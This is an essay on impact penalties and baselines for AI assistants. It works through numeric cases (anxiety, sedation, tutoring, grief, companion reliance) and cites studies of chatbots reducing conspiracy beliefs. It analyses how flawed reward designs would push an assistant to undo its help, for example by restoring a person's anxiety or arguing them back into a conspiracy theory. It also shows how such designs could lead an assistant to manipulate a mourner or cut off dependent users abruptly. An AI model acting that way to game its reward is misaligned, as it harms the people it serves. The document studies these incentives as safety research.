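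Random content is a worse stand-in when the system is an assistant, because random replies could alarm someone who is already anxious. Suppose the person's anxiety would stay at 8 without an assistant but rise to 9 with random replies. With 9 as the baseline, the assistant receives a penalty of 20 for leaving them at 8 for 20 steps, but none for frightening them until they reach 9 at step 1. General information about anxiety, like the material Woebot's control group received, would be safer, though it might also help the person a little.

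### When a friend would have helped anyway

Even a perfect estimate of the do-nothing course can give a misleading measure of what the assistant did. Suppose a friend was going to phone at step 2 and permanently bring the person's score to 3. The assistant calms the person at step 1, so the friend never needs to phone. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect and so prevents a second cause from producing it.

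The inaction baseline is now 8 at step 1 and 3 afterwards. If the assistant keeps the person calm, it loses only 5 and earns 45, compared with −50 in the original case. The assistant did the same thing in both cases, but it no longer has an incentive to undo the calm. With an inaction rollout that looks ten steps ahead, the assistant loses nothing, because the person would be at 3 by then either way.

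A defender of the penalty can say that this is correct, because the penalty is meant to measure the difference the agent makes, and the friend would have calmed the person anyway. That is convincing when the effect is good. But suppose the assistant persuades someone to stop taking their heart medicine, and a friend would have persuaded them a day later. The measured impact is one day without medicine, but most people would hold the assistant's developers responsible for the days after that as well. The anxiety score also doesn't measure the effect on the friendship. If the person often turns to the assistant instead of the friend, the friend may stop phoning.

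A causal graph avoids part of the problem. For tasks with a clear goal state, Lindner and colleagues propose that the designer use a graph to find everything the goal state causes, and stop the agent from undoing those effects. If the goal is a calm person and calm leads to better sleep, the agent may not undo the better sleep, whether or not a friend would also have calmed the person. But this only determines which effects the agent may undo, and doesn't measure how much harm the agent did.

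Pre-emption is closely related to cases in which two causes act together and either alone would have been enough. Suppose a person gets reassuring messages from two apps, and either app's messages alone would raise the person's dependence to 4. If one app did nothing, the other would still keep the person dependent, so each app's do-nothing course already includes the dependence. Neither app loses any reward for it, and neither can reduce it by tapering its own messages. The dependence counts as an impact only if the designers treat the two apps as one agent and compare them with a world that has neither.

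## How long the change should last and whether it can be undone

Offsetting is a fault only if the change should have lasted longer. An assistant that calms someone and then restores their anxiety has counted as a failure so far, on the assumption that the calm was meant to last. A machine that sedates a patient for an operation and wakes them afterwards also undoes its own effect, as it should. An impact penalty contains no term for how long a change should last.

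### When undoing is part of the task

Lindner et al. and Krakovna et al. both distinguish, as in the front door example, between undoing a step towards the task, which is desirable, and undoing the task's result, which is not.

A rule can let a machine reverse the steps toward its goal but not the effects of reaching it. With a person, whether a change is a step or the goal can depend on how the designer describes the task. If the task is to complete an operation, sedation is only a step, and the machine may wake the patient afterward. If the task is to sedate the patient, unconsciousness is the goal, and the rule forbids the machine to reverse what follows from it. The rule also doesn't cover an effect that someone wants for its own sake but only for a while, such as comfort after a death.

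Naiff and Goel accept some short-term offsetting, and they think that even undesirable offsetting may do little harm if it happens soon after the change, whereas reversing an old change is worse. This fits teaching, since a pupil may have chosen a course of study based on what they learned. Sedation is an exception, because reversing it is most dangerous soon after the surgeon has begun.

Their review also describes a penalty based on how much the gap has changed since the previous step. The agent loses reward when the gap widens and regains it when the gap narrows, so the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. In the anxiety case, ignoring discounting, an assistant with an event reward of 50 would earn 45 if the person were still calm at step 20, and 50 if it had restored the anxiety by then. It would no longer gain by hurrying, but it would still gain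 5 by restoring the anxiety.

### Four tasks with different endings

Suppose a change creates a gap of 5 from the do-nothing course at step 1 and lasts until the assistant ends it. The table uses the earlier event reward of 50, given when the change first appears, and state reward of 6 per step. The stepwise totals leave out rollouts.

| Baseline and reward | Change lasts 1 step | Change lasts 10 steps | Change lasts 20 steps |
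|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, event reward | 45 | 0 | −50 |
| Inaction, state reward | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Stepwise inaction, event reward | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Stepwise inaction, state reward | −4 | 50 | 115 |

Every combination in the table favours either the shortest change or the longest, so none would lead the assistant to choose ten steps, even if that were the right length.

Suppose an operation takes ten steps, and a sedative drip keeps the patient asleep until the assistant stops it. With the inaction baseline and an event reward, the assistant gets the highest return by waking the patient at step 2, during the operation. With the same baseline and a state reward, it keeps them asleep for all 20 steps. With the stepwise baseline, it also keeps them asleep with either reward, because waking them counts as a new change.

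The designer can correct this by giving the state reward only during the operation. In the anxiety case a time limit only postponed the offsetting, but here the surgeon wants it postponed. With the inaction baseline, waking the patient after step 10 earns 60 − 50 = 10, waking them after step 1 earns 1, and never waking them earns 60 − 100 = −40. The stepwise baseline still gives the wrong answer, since the assistant earns 55 by leaving the patient asleep and 50 by waking them.

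An AI tutor can't easily remove what a pupil has learned, but it can choose a method whose effects wear off. Suppose that what the pupil learns from thorough teaching lasts all 20 steps, while what they learn by cramming gets them through a test at step 1 and is forgotten by step 2. With the inaction baseline and an event reward, the tutor gets 45 for cramming and −50 for thorough teaching. With the stepwise baseline without rollouts, it gets 45 for either.

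Adding rollouts makes the stepwise baseline worse for this task. If the rollouts compare the two forecasts ten steps ahead, crammed knowledge is gone by then, so a tutor who crams gets no penalty and earns 50. Thorough teaching still leaves a gap of 5 between the forecasts, so it earns 45. The rollouts were meant to catch delayed harm, but they also penalize benefits that last.

A state reward corrects the order under both baselines, ranking thorough teaching above cramming. Thorough teaching earns 20 with the inaction baseline and 115 with the stepwise baseline without rollouts, while cramming earns 1 with either. The designer would have to keep checking what the pupil knows, since a single test can't show whether the knowledge has lasted.

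**Consolation.** A mourner's grief usually eases over time, and comfort should fade with it. Suppose that without help the grief score would fall from 8 to 3 over 20 steps, a quarter of a point per step. An assistant can lower it by a further 2 points at step 1, with this effect fading by itself over ten steps. The assistant could instead withdraw the comfort at step 2, or lower the grief to 3 immediately and permanently, perhaps by persuading the mourner that the relationship had not mattered much. The event reward of 50 is given when the mourner first feels some relief from the assistant's help, and the state reward of 6 applies at every step where the grief score is 3.

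| Course of action | Inaction, event reward | Inaction, state reward | Stepwise inaction, event reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort that fades by itself | 39 | −5 | 48 |
| Comfort withdrawn at step 2 | 48 | 4 | 46.2 |
| Grief removed at step 1 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 45.25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The inaction baseline with an event reward leads the assistant to cut the comfort short. A state reward leads it to remove the grief altogether under both the inaction and stepwise baselines. Only the stepwise baseline with an event reward favours comfort that fades at the mourner's own pace. It does so because the comfort in this example fades without further action. If the assistant had to keep talking to the mourner to sustain the comfort, each conversation would add a new penalty.

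**Reliance on the assistant.** Neither baseline gives the assistant a reason to withdraw its help gradually, although the earlier tapering calculation favoured the inaction baseline. If reliance has reached 4, the assistant can end it in one step or lower it by one point per step. Under the inaction baseline, going slowly adds penalties of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the assistant does better by stopping suddenly. Under the stepwise baseline, both ways of withdrawing bring a total penalty of 4, and leaving the reliance in place brings none.

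A state reward for calm gives the person little protection. Each calm step earns the assistant a net 1 under the inaction baseline, so the assistant would stop suddenly even if that made the person anxious again for five steps. With an event reward, the assistant has already received its reward, and those anxious steps would even lower its penalty.

### What undoing means for a person

These totals count a return to an old score as a return to the old state, but the two can differ. In one of the gridworlds from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. It can push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't recreate the starting state. Similarly, a person who becomes anxious again is back at a score of 8, but they now remember being calm.

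In the box experiment, an agent that received extra reward for keeping the starting state reachable lost that reward whichever way it moved the box. It therefore took the fastest route and pushed the box into a corner, as an agent without the extra reward did. In two harder gridworlds, one with two boxes and one with three, each agent caused two and three side effects per episode, respectively.

Memory may or may not remove the incentive to make someone anxious again, depending on the deviation measure. In the table below, the baseline is inaction and the event reward is 50. Having been calm adds a gap of 2 on a memory scale, which the assistant can't reverse. One row uses the larger of the two gaps, as Naiff and Goel suggest for comparing many features at once. The last two rows use the reachability measures, with β = 1.

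| Deviation measure | Keep the person calm | Restore the anxiety at step 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety score alone | −50 | 45 | 0 |
| Anxiety gap plus memory gap | −90 | 5 | 0 |
| Larger of the two gaps | −50 | 7 | 0 |
| Unreachability of the baseline state | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0 |

Adding memory to the score doesn't remove the incentive to offset. The assistant still gains 95 by restoring the anxiety, because the memory gap is the same whether or not it does so. If that gap were 3 instead of 2, restoring the anxiety would earn −15, and the assistant would do best by never helping.

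The reachability measures do remove the incentive to make the person anxious again. Suppose the person can be in three states: anxious without ever having been calm, calm, or anxious after having been calm. Once the assistant has helped, it can still reach the last two states but never the first. Relative reachability therefore gives a loss of one third at every step, or about 6.7 over 20 steps, whether the person stays calm or not. This means the assistant also gains nothing by keeping them calm, so a designer who wants the calm to last must still reward it.

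The stepwise baseline comes closest to treating the return of anxiety as a second change, because it penalizes the assistant another 5 for it. But the penalty depends only on the size of the change, and someone who has spent a month free of anxiety may find its return harder to bear than the anxiety they were used to.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Paul argues that people can't choose such an experience in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and comparing them. Lasting calm may be such an experience for someone who has been anxious since childhood. They can't say in advance how long they would want it to last, and a trial period would leave them changed even if they ended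 it, because they would know what they were giving up.

Richard Pettigrew disputes that this rules out ordinary decision-making. He argues that someone who doesn't know how much they will value an experience can treat that like any other uncertainty and use other people's reports to assign probabilities. If an anxious person thinks there is a 70% chance they would rate each calm step at 6 and a 30% chance they would rate it at −2, the expected value is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. Paul worries that people who decide this way let evidence about others replace their own view of how they want to live.

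Pettigrew's method lets an assistant calculate an expected value, and most requests for calm probably don't raise Paul's problem, because someone who has been anxious for a fortnight remembers what calm is like. But even an accurate expected value doesn't make the experience reversible. In the unlikely case that the person dislikes being calm, the assistant can restore their anxiety but can't restore their earlier ignorance of what calm is like.

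### Whether changed beliefs last

The stepwise totals also depend on whether a change lasts without further support. The most detailed evidence comes from attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

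In the first experiment, with about 760 believers, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.24 to 2.31. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the estimated effect would still have been 12.7 points.

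In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory under discussion fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. In their first experiment, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by an average of 3.05 points right after the conversation. An assistant permitted to change only the belief under discussion would lose reward for that wider shift.

These figures come from a version of the paper that the researchers have since corrected. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added a correction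 to *Data from* (2024), the public record of the study's data. The correction gives screened samples of 748 and 1,346 for the two experiments and still reports that the effect remained after two months.

Other experiments support the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a reduction even when people thought the AI was a human. A separate team found that chatbots also reduced conspiracy beliefs about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

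In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used experiments with 1,290 and 903 participants to investigate why the conversations work. Belief still fell when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This may help to explain why the earlier change lasted, since people can remember a reason after the conversation ends. But the new experiments measured belief immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether changes based on facts last longer than changes based on reassurance.

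Some changes fade. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works* (WashU, 2026) reports on an experiment with 4,293 registered voters. Some read a short AI-written article correcting a false claim about elections before reading a misleading article that promoted it. The correction lowered their confidence in the claim by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later. The voters read an article instead of arguing with a chatbot about their own reasons, and many may not have held the belief to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

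Two experiments suggest that one conversation with a chatbot could also make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the experiments, which involved 1,514 adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a chatbot about their theory, read a fact sheet, or discussed cats and dogs. An inaction rollout would have to predict this lower susceptibility before the future event had happened.

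If the two-month result holds, correcting a belief is like thorough teaching. With the inaction baseline and an event reward, the AI would gain by arguing the person back into the conspiracy theory.

### When the assistant is withdrawn

Conspiracy believers didn't need to keep talking to the chatbot for the effect to last, but people who rely on an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance, may lose the benefit when the companion changes or disappears. Companies have caused such losses several times, and researchers have studied how users reacted.

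In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that many users felt their companion had become a different individual. Those users were more likely to mourn the old version and to value the new one less. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, Jaime Banks collected accounts from its users, some of whom described the loss as a death. Users of general-purpose assistants can react similarly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after protests. Huiqian Lai (2026) studied posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that some people depended on it for their work, while others were attached to it as a companion.

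Such accounts show that taking an assistant away does not always return its users to where they were before, though they can't show how common the distress is, because people who post about a loss are probably more attached than most. Under the inaction baseline, withdrawing the assistant can still lower a penalty based on an anxiety score. Suppose a companion keeps someone's anxiety at 3 for ten steps when it would otherwise have been 8, and the companion's sudden removal leaves it at 9 for the next ten. The gap from the baseline shrinks from 5 to 1, so the total penalty is 50 + 10 = 60, compared with 100 if the companion had stayed. Leaving lowers the penalty by 40, although the person ends up more anxious than if they had never used the companion.

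In all three cases the company decided when the change would happen, so these accounts give little evidence of how people would respond to a gradual withdrawal they had agreed to. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a large penalty could prompt the system to ask its designer for feedback instead of simply reducing its reward. An assistant could likewise treat growing reliance as a reason to ask the person whether they are ready to manage with fewer messages. This would at least allow for an agreement, and the assistant would have no reward to gain by cutting the person off overnight.
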